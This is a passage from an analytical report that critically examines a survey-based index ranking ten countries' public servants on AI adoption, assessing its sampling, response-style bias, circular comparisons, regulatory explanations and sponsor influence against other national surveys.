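$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{342}} \approx 0.053$$

or about 5 points either way. The true share would probably be between 40% and 50%.

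The margin of error is wider for a difference between two countries than for one country's figure, because both figures are uncertain. It is about 7 points for most percentages in this survey. Some gaps between France and other countries are much larger. The share who had never used AI at work was 15 points higher in France than in Japan, and optimism was 13 points lower in France than in Germany. But the three-point gaps between France and Germany on investment in AI tools and between Germany and the UK on optimism could easily be due to chance.

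For the overall scores, the calculation also needs the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual respondents' scores spread around their country's average. Public First hasn't published it. The figures below assume a standard deviation of 20 points in every country. This is an assumption, not a finding. It would put roughly two-thirds of French respondents between 22 and 62, which seems plausible for a score that averages many answers. France and Japan would then have to differ by

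$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{20^2}{342} + \frac{20^2}{372}} \approx 2.9$$

points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The table applies the same test to other pairs, using the unrounded averages of the published indicator scores. It assumes 334 respondents each for the United States and Saudi Arabia, the survey's average per country.

| Pair | Gap in points | Gap needed | Larger than chance would explain? |
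|---|---|---|---|
| France and Japan | 1.0 | 2.9 | No |
| France and Germany | 1.8 | 3.1 | No |
| France and United States | 2.8 | 3.0 | Borderline |
| United Kingdom and United States | 2.6 | 3.0 | No |
| Germany and United Kingdom | 3.6 | 3.1 | Just |
| France and United Kingdom | 5.4 | 3.0 | Yes |
| France and Saudi Arabia | 24.4 | 3.0 | Yes |

Some of these results depend on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 15, a gap of about 2.3 points would be enough to distinguish two countries, and both France and the UK would be distinguishable from the United States. With a standard deviation of 25, the gap would have to be about 3.8 points, and Germany would no longer be distinguishable from the UK. The other results in the table hold in both cases. The one-point gap between France and Japan would be distinguishable only if the standard deviation were below 7, which would mean that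 most people in each country had nearly the same score. That is hard to believe of France, where almost half had never used AI at work.

The scores of the four lowest countries (the United States, Germany, Japan and France) are all less than three points apart, so their true order could easily differ from the published one. France is still the best guess for last place. If the samples were random and we had no prior reason to favour any country, there would be about a two in three chance that France has the lowest true score.

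### Who joins an online panel

These margins are too narrow, because Public First's respondents came from opt-in panels rather than random samples. Panel companies recruit members through adverts on social media and search engines, and through websites that offer rewards. Members need internet access, spare time and patience for online forms. A hospital porter is probably less likely to join than someone with a desk job, and people at ease online may also be quicker to try a chatbot.

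Pew Research Center tested how much this matters for surveys of US adults. In the summer of 2021, it surveyed 29,937 people, with about 5,000 in each of three opt-in samples and three panels recruited at random (*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*). It compared their answers with 28 benchmarks from high-quality government sources, on topics such as voting, health and employment. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) reports that the opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the random panels by 2.6.

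In a random sample of 5,000 people, the margin of error is at most 1.4 points. Most of the 5.8 points therefore came from who took part and how they answered, and a bigger sample wouldn't have removed it. Pew had weighted its samples to resemble the population, a step that Public First doesn't mention. The opt-in samples were close on how people had voted in 2020, but they overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked for pay in the past week by 12. The employment error matters more here because it suggests that people with jobs are harder to reach through such panels, and everyone surveyed for the index is supposed to have a job.

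If panels distorted the results equally in every country, the distortion would cancel out in a ranking. Equal distortion is roughly plausible between France, Germany and the UK, but less so between Germany and India. The best evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a much larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, including all ten in the index. Gillespie and colleagues also used online panels, and they warn that respondents in emerging economies tend to be younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the population. In their Indian sample, 87% had a university degree and the average age was 38, compared with 31% and 52 in the German sample.

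India's population is younger than Germany's, so only part of this contrast is distortion. Indian government staff probably have degrees more often than other Indian adults, so a panel full of graduates may misrepresent them less than it would the whole population. But Public First doesn't publish its respondents' age or education, so the only difference readers can check between the Indian and German samples is that India's has a larger share of national government staff.

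Gillespie and colleagues compared countries again with age and education held constant, and the differences between advanced and emerging economies remained. This makes it unlikely that the high Indian and Saudi scores in the index come only from younger, better-educated respondents. But a 40-year-old Indian graduate who fills in online surveys for money may be keener on technology than one who doesn't, and adjusting for age and education wouldn't correct for that. Online panels may also skew results within a single country, since other surveys of French public servants have produced very different results.

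### How people answer

Two people with the same opinion can tick different boxes on a survey because they have different habits of answering, which researchers call response styles. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) describes four: a tendency to agree, a tendency to disagree, a preference for the ends of the scale, and a preference for the middle.

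A tendency to choose extreme answers can have a large effect on a country's score. Suppose a question has five options worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and in each of two countries 80% of respondents lean towards yes and 20% towards no. If everyone in the first country chooses a "somewhat" option, its average is 65. If everyone in the second chooses a "strongly" option, its average is 80. The countries are 15 points apart even though the same share of people agree. If opinion were evenly split, both would average 50, so the tendency moves a country's score further from 50 in whichever direction its people already lean.

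In a study of 26 countries, Harzing found that people in Northern and Western Europe agreed less often and disagreed more often than people in Southern Europe and most of Latin America. France fell between the two groups. Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the middle option most often. Indian respondents often used the ends of the scale and rarely the middle. Research Live's *Lost in translation?* also reports that Japanese respondents prefer the middle of the scale, but that China differs from Japan, so one can't assume a single "Asian" style. These habits would tend to lower the index scores of Germany, the UK and especially Japan, and to raise India's, because most people there lean towards the positive.

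Japan's results look consistent with this. More people there than in France had used AI at work, yet the two countries' overall scores are almost the same. The question about use is factual, so modesty is less likely to affect the answers. If Japanese respondents answered the other questions cautiously, correcting for that would move Japan up and leave France more clearly in last place. Adjusting for answering habits therefore wouldn't necessarily improve the European countries' positions.

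Reversing the scores on questions about barriers offers some protection, because a person who agrees with everything gains points on some questions and loses them on others. How well this works depends on how many questions are reversed, which Public First hasn't said. Reversal also doesn't correct for a tendency to choose extreme answers. Harzing found that asking people to rank options by preference removed the differences in response style, while switching from a five-point to a seven-point scale barely changed people's tendency to agree or disagree.

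People may also hesitate to criticise their employer, particularly when the employer is the state. *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys* (Van Dijk et al., 2009) reports that response styles tend to be stronger in countries where people conform more. For a Saudi official, AI in government is a programme that the leadership has made part of its national strategy, Vision 2030. The official may doubt that the answers are anonymous, since the panel company has to know whom to pay. In Saudi Arabia 95% of respondents were optimistic about AI in the public sector, more than in any other country, but the published results do not show how many gave that answer out of politeness.

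But the Saudi respondents did report problems. Half thought their training focused more on compliance than practical skills, and 29% said AI was difficult to fit into existing systems. Complaining about a training course is safer than complaining about a national strategy, so this is only modest reassurance that they answered candidly. Public First also reports that a surprisingly high 79% of Saudi respondents use AI for advanced or technical tasks, compared with 17% in the UK. Real differences in use may explain part of that gap, but Saudi respondents may also have interpreted "advanced" more loosely, or the Saudi panel may have included more technical staff.

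Indian respondents said yes to flattering questions, with 91% reporting that AI saved time, but over 70% also admitted having used it without their manager knowing. Someone who says yes to everything would give both answers, but so would an honest person who uses AI a lot. The second explanation fits somewhat better, because only 29% said that their organisation had a formal AI policy, and the figure would probably be higher if respondents were agreeing with whatever they were asked.

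Differences in answering habits also probably don't fully explain the largest gaps. If every Saudi respondent answered every five-point question one step more favourably than a French respondent with the same opinion, Saudi Arabia would score 25 points higher, which is about the actual gap. A bias that large and uniform is unlikely, especially since some questions are reversed. A smaller bias is quite possible, and it could still affect the ranking. If one in five of a country's respondents answered every question one step too favourably, its score would rise by five points, enough to move it from Germany's position to Brazil's.

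### The same pattern in the general public

The Melbourne-KPMG survey took place between November 2024 and January 2025, about a year before the index's survey. It found a similar divide, though most of its questions weren't about government. In emerging economies, 57% of people trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Similarly, 72% of workers in emerging economies regularly used AI at work, compared with 49% in advanced ones. The table lists the index scores beside the general public's average trust in AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the share of the public who had received any AI training or education.

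| Country | Index score | Public's trust in AI (1–7) | Public with AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 66 | 4.6 | 60% |
| Singapore | 58 | 4.3 | 45% |
| India | 58 | 5.2 | 64% |
| South Africa | 55 | 4.6 | 53% |
| Brazil | 49 | 4.4 | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 47 | 3.9 | 27% |
| United States | 45 | 3.8 | 28% |
| Germany | 44 | 3.5 | 20% |
| Japan | 43 | 3.5 | 21% |
| France | 42 | 3.5 | 24% |

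Countries rank in nearly the same order on public trust in AI as on the index, which is supposed to describe conditions inside government offices. The rank correlation is 0.90, where 1 would mean identical orders, although much of this comes from the wide gap between the top five countries and the bottom five. Public servants may share their country's attitude to AI, or the same answering habits may affect both surveys. In either case, a low score is weak evidence that a government has done worse than its country's businesses or schools.

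The Melbourne-KPMG survey doesn't independently confirm that the divide is real, because it shares the index's weaknesses. Both use online panels and rating scales that national habits of answering can skew. The survey does contain evidence against simple yes-saying, since people who agree with everything should report high risks as well as high trust. India scored 3.4 out of 5 on perceived risks from AI, the same as Germany, the UK and the United States, while its trust was far higher.

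Public First would presumably reply that the scores reflect real differences between the countries. Saudi Arabia rolled out AI tools from the centre, and 65% of its respondents had enterprise-level tools. In Singapore, where central agencies supply shared platforms and guidance, 79% said they understood what data they could share with AI, and 58% knew exactly whom to ask when they had a problem. A general liking for AI wouldn't on its own produce answers as specific as these.

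The table offers some support for this reply. A straight line fitted through the ten countries predicts each index score from the public's trust. Saudi Arabia scores about ten points above the line and Singapore about five, and these are the two countries where Public First gives most credit to central direction. India scores about five points below, which matches Public First's view that India's systems lag behind its staff's enthusiasm. With only ten countries, this is suggestive at best. France, Germany, the UK, the United States and Japan are all within two points of the line, so their public servants report roughly what the public's trust would predict.

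Even real differences in attitude don't necessarily favour the high scorers. Gillespie and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2024, AI use at work rose in the 17 countries they had surveyed before, while trust in AI fell in most of them. In Brazil, the share of people worried about AI rose from half to three-quarters. The researchers think that people who used the tools more came to know their faults. If so, some of the enthusiasm that earns points in the index may come from people who are new to the tools. Gillespie and colleagues also write in a note that finding out which countries lead in adoption "requires a different methodology to public attitude surveys".

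### Europe compared with whom?

Min compared European governments with "global peers", but the result depends on which countries count as peers. The three European countries average 44.3 points, and the United States and Japan average 44.0. With the assumed standard deviation of 20, chance could explain a gap of up to about two points, so the index provides no evidence that these three countries lag behind the other two.

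Five of the ten countries in the index belong to the G7, a group of large advanced economies, and they score between 42 and 47. Of the other five, only Singapore is an advanced economy. With so few countries, the index can't show whether low scores come from being European or from being a large, rich country with a public that is wary of AI. Singapore shows that a rich country can score well, but it is a city-state with a single level of government, which makes it an awkward model for Germany.

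France and Germany are also a poor sample of the EU's 27 members. The Melbourne-KPMG survey covered 22 of them and scored public trust in AI out of 7. France and Germany both scored 3.5, and only Finland scored lower, at 3.2. Spain and Latvia scored 4.3, the same as Singapore. The unweighted average of the 22 was 3.8, the same as the United States. Half of Lithuanians had received some AI training, compared with a fifth of Germans. These figures describe the general public, so they can't show how Spanish or Latvian public servants would have scored. But since trust tracks the index so closely, a survey of more EU countries would probably have produced a higher European average.

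The lead of Saudi Arabia, India, Singapore and South Africa over the G7 countries is too large to be due to chance. It is probably also too large to come only from differences in survey panels and answering habits, though these may well have inflated it. The gap between France and the UK is also reliable, at least as a difference in what respondents said. The ranking does not reliably establish the order of the United States, Germany, Japan and France, and France's last place is only a reasonable guess.

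## Whether rules, tools and training explain the differences

Public First explains the gaps between countries by arguing that public servants use AI well where leaders permit it, the employer supplies approved tools, and training fits the job. Its factsheet on Germany adds that European regulation and a habit of caution slow AI use. The evidence on these working conditions is weaker than its large percentage gaps suggest, and judging by the country scores, EU law explains at most a small part of the differences between countries.

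### The case for better working conditions

In the strongest version of the argument, a caseworker whose manager has approved AI for drafting letters doesn't have to wonder whether she is breaking a rule. If the office supplies the tool, she doesn't need a personal account, and citizens' data stay in a system the office controls. Training built around casework shows her where to start. Once the tool works inside the case-management system, she can use it for more than drafting, and so can colleagues who would never have looked for it.

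To support this, Public First compared respondents who scored high on an indicator with those who scored low:

| Indicator | What respondents reported | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Feeling confident using AI | 91% | 45% |
| Empowerment | Ineffective AI use among junior colleagues (leaders only) | 13% | 62% |
| Embedding | Benefits from using AI for advanced or technical work | 61% | 17% |
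| Embedding | Saving over an hour with AI (staff aged 55 and over) | 58% | 16% |
| Enthusiasm | AI use increasing over the past year | 86% | 27% |
| Enthusiasm | Job satisfaction | 67% | 36% |

Some of the results on training fit the claim that a course has to be useful and that attendance alone does little. Where training was mandatory but felt like an afterthought, 32% of respondents still named not knowing where to start as a barrier.

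Singapore is the best example from outside the survey. According to GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI*, about 80% of the country's 150,000 public sector workers have used AI tools at work. GovInsider credits shared infrastructure and central teams, which save each agency from building its own system. But people in Singapore also trust AI more than people in France, Germany or the UK do, so its government started with an advantage.

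The 91% figure for confident public servants is not evidence that a national AI policy produces that level of confidence. ITIF, and Public First in its summary at the top of the index's page, described it as the share "in countries with clear guidance", but further down the page Public First gives it as the share in high-empowerment workplaces. In Singapore, which Public First treats as its model for clear rules, 85% felt confident.

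### Comparisons that are partly circular

Public First counts confidence in using AI towards the index's education score, and confidence that one's use is permitted towards its empowerment score. The greater confidence of staff in high-scoring countries therefore explains little, because it helped to produce the high scores. The comparison of 91% with 45% is less directly circular, since it groups people by empowerment rather than education, but the two kinds of confidence are close enough that many people will have both or neither.

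Sorting people by a score and then comparing them on one of its components creates a gap even when the components are unrelated. Suppose a score counts the yeses to five yes-or-no questions, and everyone answers by tossing a coin. If "high" means four or five yeses and "low" means one or none, 83% of the high group will have said yes to any single question, compared with 17% of the low group, a gap of 66 points.

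Several of Public First's findings have this problem. For example, 45% of people in low-education settings said that not knowing where to start limited their use of AI. But the education score already includes whether people report a lack of guidance as a barrier, so giving that answer helps put someone in the low group.

The comparisons based on embedding are more useful, because Public First's measure of whether AI is built into office systems doesn't obviously include saving an hour. The result for older staff, the most interesting in the table, suggests that AI inside ordinary software reaches people who wouldn't have sought it out. It could also mean that older people in high-embedding workplaces have different jobs, such as technical ones.

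Job satisfaction isn't part of the index, so it is a helpful check. Public First puts this result under the heading "Enthusiasm creates an engaged workforce", but it seems likelier that people who are happy at work are more positive about most things there, including the software, the training and the boss. If so, that general positivity would widen the gaps in the other comparisons too.

### What causes what

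Even if the questions didn't overlap, the comparisons couldn't show that better conditions lead to better use. Keen staff may seek out training, learn the rules and find out whom to ask, while colleagues with no interest in AI may not know that a policy exists. Managers may also buy tools and write rules because their staff already use AI. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, surveyed more than a thousand civil servants in twelve US states and found that a quarter used generative AI for work. Its researcher concluded that adoption had outpaced safeguards and training. If so, use came before the rules in those states.

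The mix of nationalities is another problem, because Public First appears to have pooled respondents from all ten countries. In Singapore 85% felt confident using AI, and in Japan Public First found that only about 20% did. Suppose that clear rules made no difference to anybody's confidence, but that 80% of a high-empowerment group came from Singapore and 20% from Japan, with the proportions reversed in the low group. The shares who felt confident would be

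$$0.8 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 20 = 72 \qquad 0.2 \times 85 + 0.8 \times 20 = 33$$

That is a gap of 39 points from nationality alone, close to the 46 points Public First reports. The real groups drew on ten countries in proportions Public First hasn't published, so the effect of the mix of countries could be much smaller. Public First could check this by comparing people within each country, ideally people of similar age in similar jobs.

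Confidence is also a poor predictor of AI use. Japan had far fewer people who felt confident than Germany did, but slightly more who had used AI at work.

A government could find out what works by changing conditions in some offices before others. It might take 80 benefit offices and draw lots to form four groups of 20. One group would get clear rules, another an approved tool, another both, and the last would wait. Researchers would record AI use from computer logs, along with processing times and errors, before the change and six months later. The effect of the rules would be

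$$(\text{rules}_{\text{after}} - \text{rules}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{waiting}_{\text{after}} - \text{waiting}_{\text{before}})$$

If AI use rose from 30% to 55% in offices with new rules and from 30% to 45% in offices still waiting for them, the rules would have added 10 points, not 25, because AI use is rising in most places anyway. French inspectors at IGAS and two other inspectorates recommend comparing conditions before and after an AI system is introduced, including service quality and staff workload. Without comparison offices, growth that would have happened anyway would be counted as an effect of the system.

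Results from the group with both rules and tools would test Public First's claim that the indicators reinforce each other. Some governments have run trials that only hand out a tool, but these can't show what permission or training adds.

### Shadow AI

Public First found that 64% of enthusiastic AI users in low-enablement workplaces used personal logins, and 70% used AI for work without their manager knowing. It calls these "clear signs" that a lack of suitable tools drives shadow AI. But it gives no matching figures for enthusiasts whose employers provide good tools. If 70% of them also used AI without their manager knowing, a lack of tools would not explain the secrecy.

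The figure for personal logins is also partly circular, because using a personal account lowers a person's enablement score and so makes them more likely to fall in the low-enablement group.

Using AI without a manager's knowledge also doesn't necessarily break the rules. An official might edit an email with an approved assistant and not mention it. The use of personal logins is a better measure of shadow AI, though some employers may allow that too.

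The Indian results fit badly with the idea that poor tools are the main cause of hidden AI use and personal logins. According to Public First, 63% of Indian respondents said their organisation had invested in AI tools, more than twice the German share. Yet both practices were at least as common among all Indian respondents as among poorly equipped enthusiasts across the survey. One reason may be that few Indian workplaces have a formal policy. Another is that access varies between organisations, so many offices can lack tools even if the country has plenty in total.

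Most people who use AI in their personal lives also use it at work, even where access is poor. In low-enablement organisations, 33% of personal users never used AI in their jobs, compared with 28% in the United States as a whole. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but the gap would probably be larger if access to approved tools determined whether people used AI at work.

The IGAS report gives Public First some support. It attributes the spread of shadow AI in French government to both staff enthusiasm and the inadequate tools on offer. The inspectors argue that departments can phase it out quickly only by giving staff secure alternatives. Their judgement is informed by more than 120 interviews and by questionnaires to ministries and other bodies, but they didn't measure how the use of personal accounts changed when an approved tool arrived.

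### Regulation and caution

In the German factsheet, Public First writes that the regulatory environment "does little to incentivise adoption". It cites data protection law, the EU AI Act (which regulates AI according to risk), strict cloud-security requirements and the "EuroStack", a plan for Europe to rely less on foreign technology companies.

IGAS describes how such rules could slow adoption. Many systems that a government might want, such as those that help decide who gets benefits, fall into the AI Act's high-risk category. Public bodies also face stricter demands than businesses for audits and records of how a system reached its results, and meeting these demands reduces the net benefit of using AI. The inspectors think the rules also improve decisions and public trust, so they don't conclude that the rules are a mistake.

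If EU law were a major cause of the differences, Germany and France should score well below similar countries outside the EU. The table shows averages of Public First's published scores.

| Indicator | Germany and France | UK, United States and Japan | Other five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm | 47.5 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Education | 47.5 | 48.0 | 61.0 |
| Enablement | 41.5 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
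| Empowerment | 40.5 | 44.7 | 57.8 |
| Embedding | 36.5 | 39.3 | 51.4 |
| Overall | 42.7 | 44.9 | 57.3 |

The two EU countries trail the UK, the United States and Japan by 2.2 points overall, only just more than chance would explain if individual scores have a spread of 20 points. They trail the other five countries by 14.6 points. Even if EU law caused the entire 2.2-point gap, it would account for about 15% of the 14.6-point gap.

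The pattern across indicators fits the regulation argument. Germany and France match the three non-EU countries on enthusiasm and nearly match them on education, but score lower on permission, tools and integration, where one would expect legal obstacles to matter. However, about half of the overall gap disappears without the UK, which kept its own version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) after leaving the EU. This weakens the case that data protection explains the gap.

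Timing also makes the AI Act a less likely explanation. Its main duties for high-risk systems weren't due to take effect until August 2026, months after the survey, though managers may have held back in anticipation. By late 2025 the Act already required organisations using AI to make sure their staff understood it well enough, which should have encouraged training.

Japan shows that a government can be cautious without a law like the AI Act. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* describes the country as putting adoption first and shaping norms through guidance. Yet Japan tied with France for the lowest empowerment score, and more than a quarter of Japanese respondents said their organisation discouraged or restricted AI. This caution doesn't seem to come from a general refusal at the top either, since a Japanese government survey, reported in MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI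 use by 2027* (2026), found that about 90% of government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025. But an agency counts as a user even if only a few staff have access, and most of the index's Japanese respondents worked for local or regional government.

Someone who blames regulation could argue that caution in Japan, Britain or the United States comes from national rules or office habits, and that EU law adds to it in Europe. Evidence from Japan and Britain gives this argument some support. Japan's guidelines require each ministry's chief AI officer to assess the risks of planned uses and report any that are likely to be high-risk to an advisory board, according to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*. Public First's *AI & the Public Sector* (2024) reports that 60% of public administration managers polled in Britain in October 2024 agreed that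 legal or regulatory barriers would make them cautious about using AI more.

But the reply changes the claim, because if national law and habit can produce scores in the 40s without the AI Act, repealing the Act might leave Germany about where it is. Some countries that scored well also have restrictive rules. India has no single law on AI use in government, but some of its departments ban AI. South Africa came fourth, even though Public First attributes its weak enablement partly to the regulatory environment and writes that many departments default to caution with sensitive data.

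Worries about data aren't especially European either. Half of all respondents named data security or privacy as a barrier, which Public First describes as consistent across countries. Public bodies in New Zealand also listed staff capability, security and privacy among their barriers, according to Digital.govt.nz, the government's digital policy website.

France has other obstacles that the index doesn't measure. IGAS cites tight operating budgets (1.6% of GDP, compared with 1.9% in other European administrations) and old computer systems that are hard to connect to AI. A French office could have clear rules and still lack the money to replace its case-management software.

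### The five recommended actions

Public First recommends the same five actions in its factsheets for Germany, the UK, India, Japan and South Africa:

- Leaders should give clear permission to use AI.
- Training should be part of everyday work.
- Policies should create a "safe harbour", meaning explicit approval for low-risk uses such as summarising and drafting.
- Staff should have access to trusted, secure AI tools.
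- Organisations should create routes for turning successful experiments into tools that everyone can use.

Public First writes that these actions "consistently support stronger AI adoption across countries", but its survey didn't observe any country before and after taking them. It also gives the same list to India, in joint second place, and Japan, in ninth, so it's hard to see how the country results shaped the advice. Public First had already recommended two of the actions, legal clarity on AI uses and support for workers to learn new skills, in its 2024 report on Britain.

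Other organisations have reached similar conclusions about skills and tools. Britain's public spending watchdog, the NAO, reported in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) that 70% of the government bodies that responded to a survey named skills as a barrier to AI. IGAS wants all French public officials to have training and secure general-purpose tools.

Some actions need stronger evidence than others. A one-page note telling staff that they may use an approved assistant to summarise public documents costs almost nothing, and a manager can withdraw it if it causes trouble. Moving a ministry's records to a new cloud provider takes years and a lot of money. The survey is enough to justify trying the note, but it provides very little evidence about whether to move the records.

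### The sponsor's interest

Some of Public First's more detailed advice would help Google sell its products. It suggests that governments improve access to AI by using cloud infrastructure to get around their old systems and by making sure procurement rules "support and encourage" cloud-delivered AI. It also suggests improving training by working with "trusted technology providers", and Google offers AI training. Extract, a British government tool that turns old planning documents into digital data, already runs on Google's Gemini model, as IGAS notes.

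The index presents its advice as Public First's own, but the advice closely resembles what Google Cloud was asking for before the survey. Google Cloud commissioned Public First's 2024 report on the British public sector, which included a poll of 415 public administration workers and an estimate that generative AI could free up £38 billion by 2030. Near the end, that report lists Google Cloud's own requests, including better-trained procurement teams with an "AI-first approach" and modern government computing built on the cloud.

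Google Cloud uses commissioned surveys in its marketing too. Two days before the index came out, *Key insights from our inaugural survey on the ROI of AI* (White, 2026) presented another such survey, on AI in the public sector. White is Google Cloud's director of marketing for that sector.

The complaints about regulation and digital sovereignty in the German factsheet also fit the Center for Data Innovation's criticism of EU technology rules. But none of the five actions requires repealing a law. On regulation, the index's page recommends only that rules be proportionate and evolve with use.

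The advice can still be right. Old computer systems are a real obstacle, and the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* also lists digital infrastructure and flexible procurement among the foundations of AI adoption. A sponsor's influence is more likely to show in what the advice leaves out. In the 2024 poll, 58% of British public administration managers agreed that vendor lock-in, where switching supplier becomes too costly or difficult, made it harder to experiment. Public First's cloud procurement advice for the index doesn't mention lock-in. IGAS, which has no commercial interest, recommends standard contract terms that would let French public bodies keep ownership of their data and change supplier.

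## Other surveys of public servants

In April 2026, two months after the index ranked France last, the French government released a survey in which 89% of responding public servants said they already used AI at work. In the index, about 55% of French respondents said they had ever used it at work. Surveys of British public servants differ almost as widely. Most of the differences come from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use.

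### Why France has figures of both 89% and 55%

The 89% comes from DITP's *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026). DITP, the French government directorate for modernising public services, collected 1,867 online responses between January and April 2026. Of the respondents, 83% viewed the arrival of AI in their work positively, 80% wanted more public servants to have it, and 73% said it had made them more productive.

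DITP surveyed only staff who were "already exposed" to AI tools, and it doesn't explain how it found them or how many didn't respond. The 89% is therefore roughly the share of staff who use AI once they have come across it at work, so a high figure is to be expected.

The two figures are easy to reconcile. If 62% of French public servants had come across AI tools at work, 89% of those people used them, and nobody else did, then use across the whole workforce would be 0.62 × 0.89, or 55%. The 62% is hypothetical, but not implausible.

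DITP's respondents were also unusually senior. The French public service has three grades: A for managers and professionals, including teachers; B for intermediate staff; and C for operational staff. Of the respondents, 84% were in grade A or above and 6% were in grade C.

A poll from the same spring makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. Craplet, Beaudoin and Aury (2026), in *Baromètre des fonctionnaires 2026*, report on 1,000 French civil servants whom the pollster Ipsos bva questioned online from 14 to 24 April 2026. CASDEN, a cooperative bank for public servants, paid for the poll. Ipsos bva set quotas so that the sample matched the civil service on sex, age, grade and branch. In this poll 49% used AI at work: 64% in grade A, 43% in grade B and 36% in grade C. With DITP's mix of grades, the same rates would give

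$$0.84 \times 64 + 0.10 \times 43 + 0.06 \times 36 \approx 60$$

Seniority would raise the figure from 49% to 60%. The remaining 29 points probably come mostly from leaving out people who had never come across AI tools at work.

The Ipsos bva poll is also the best available check on the index's French result, and the two roughly agree. In the poll, 42% had never used AI at work, compared with 45% in the index. Another 9% of the poll's respondents said the question didn't concern them. But use had risen from 39% in April 2025, and a straight line between the two polls puts it at about 45% in late November, when the index found 55%. The index's focus on office staff may explain part of this gap, since only 33% of civil servants in public hospitals used AI. The poll shares the weaknesses of online samples, but it gives no reason to think the index understated AI use in France.

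A third French survey falls in between. The magazine Acteurs Publics and Microsoft, which sells AI assistants to governments, surveyed 711 public servants from the magazine's contact file between 30 March and 1 June 2026. Of these, 47% used AI occasionally at work and 23% regularly, or 70% in total. Grade A staff made up 82% of respondents, so at the Ipsos bva rates we would again expect about 60%. The other ten points may be because people who answer a trade magazine's questionnaire on AI tend to be interested in it. Even in this group, only 6% said that their organisation had built AI into its working processes, which fits France's score of 36 for embedding, its lowest in the index.

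Opinions of AI vary with the sample too. For its *Baromètre du travail de la fonction publique 2026* (2026), the trade union confederation CFDT surveyed 1,000 public servants, including contract staff, with quotas for sex, age, grade and branch. Of these, 32% saw AI as an opportunity to work better, and 18% said it had already changed their work. The 32% is close to the 33% in the index who were optimistic about AI in the public sector, although the questions differ. DITP's 83% comes from a sample in which most people had a tool and had kept using it.

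### British staff

The British government invites its entire civil service to answer an annual questionnaire, so it does not have to choose a sample. The UK Civil Service's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) received responses from 343,961 people in 102 organisations, or 59% of staff. They answered between 23 September and 21 October 2025, just before the index's survey. At the median organisation, 27% of respondents thought that AI tools saved them an hour or more a week.

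That is a stricter test than having used AI, because someone who used it but saved only twenty minutes doesn't count. The figure also isn't the share of all civil servants, which could be somewhat lower because the tax and benefits departments, among the largest employers, both scored 22%.

Results vary greatly within this one civil service. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the government's digital service, 57% reported saving an hour, compared with 6.5% at the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*). A panel that happened to reach more policy staff than court clerks would make the British government look much further ahead.

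Smaller British surveys have reached groups keener on AI. Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025) reports 287 responses from July and August 2025, 56% of them from people who used generative AI in their daily work. All respondents worked in finance, transformation or digital roles, where one would expect high use. The Forum also sells AI training to public servants.

In November 2026 the Scottish technology publication Futurescot reported on a survey of 130 public sector staff, three-quarters of whom used their organisation's approved AI tools. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that another 15% had access to approved tools but chose not to use them. So about 83% of those with access used the tools (75 of every 90), not far from the 89% in DITP's survey. The Futurescot questionnaire had 63 questions, which probably put off people with no strong views about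 AI.

The Scottish respondents rated their trust in AI at 4.5 out of 10 on average, and 89% were wary of its tendency to make things up. Those who declined to use their approved tools rated theirs at 1.7. Many of these staff use AI every week but would still score low on enthusiasm in the index.

Estimates of British confidence also vary widely:

- The government's own research found that 28% of civil servants felt confident using AI at work, according to Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025).
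- In the Global Government Forum survey, 47% felt confident using generative AI in their daily work.
- In the index, almost 60% felt confident.

The surveys used different wording. The government published the 28% figure to promote a training campaign, so it had a reason to choose a low number. The index used an online panel, which may have raised its figure.

The share of officials who report errors also depends heavily on the question. About 42% of the Global Government Forum's respondents had come across errors that generative AI caused in their work. If all of them used it, that is three in four users. *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says* (Markson, 2026) describes a survey of 2,067 officials by the Fabian Society, a left-leaning think tank, and the FDA, a union for senior civil servants. When asked about risks, 3% gave examples of things that had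 gone wrong and 56% gave hypothetical ones. A wrong date that an official corrects before sending a letter is an error, but few people would report it as something that went wrong.

British officials seem to want AI. In the FDA union's survey, 72% of respondents, all of them members, had either introduced AI to improve their team's work or wanted to, according to *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*. In a YouGov poll of 101 middle-ranking and senior officials, 65% expected the government's AI plans to have a positive effect on the civil service, according to PublicTechnology's *Two thirds of officials expect AI to benefit government* (2025). Only 43% of British respondents in the index were optimistic, but they included council staff and junior grades.

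### Germany and other countries

German researchers have studied the same questions, but their studies do not allow a close check on the index. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ThemenRadar 2026* (2026) covers generative AI alongside 23 digital trends. It is based on 341 usable answers that a research institute and the newspaper Behörden Spiegel gathered in February 2026. Linke (2026) found that German municipalities widely expect AI to be crucial but often limit it to tasks such as translation and communication with citizens. Data protection, lack of information and organisational hurdles held them back.

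Germany also took part in a survey that the University of Ljubljana coordinates with researchers from more than 80 countries (HVF Ludwigsburg, *Global Artificial Intelligence Adoption Survey*). The German team published its results in July 2026 (HSU, *New Technical Report*, 2026). The Greek invitation offered an open link and encouraged people to share it with colleagues (Athena RC, *Global AI Adoption Survey*). If the German team recruited in the same way, its respondents selected themselves, and people who care about AI are more likely to share such a link.

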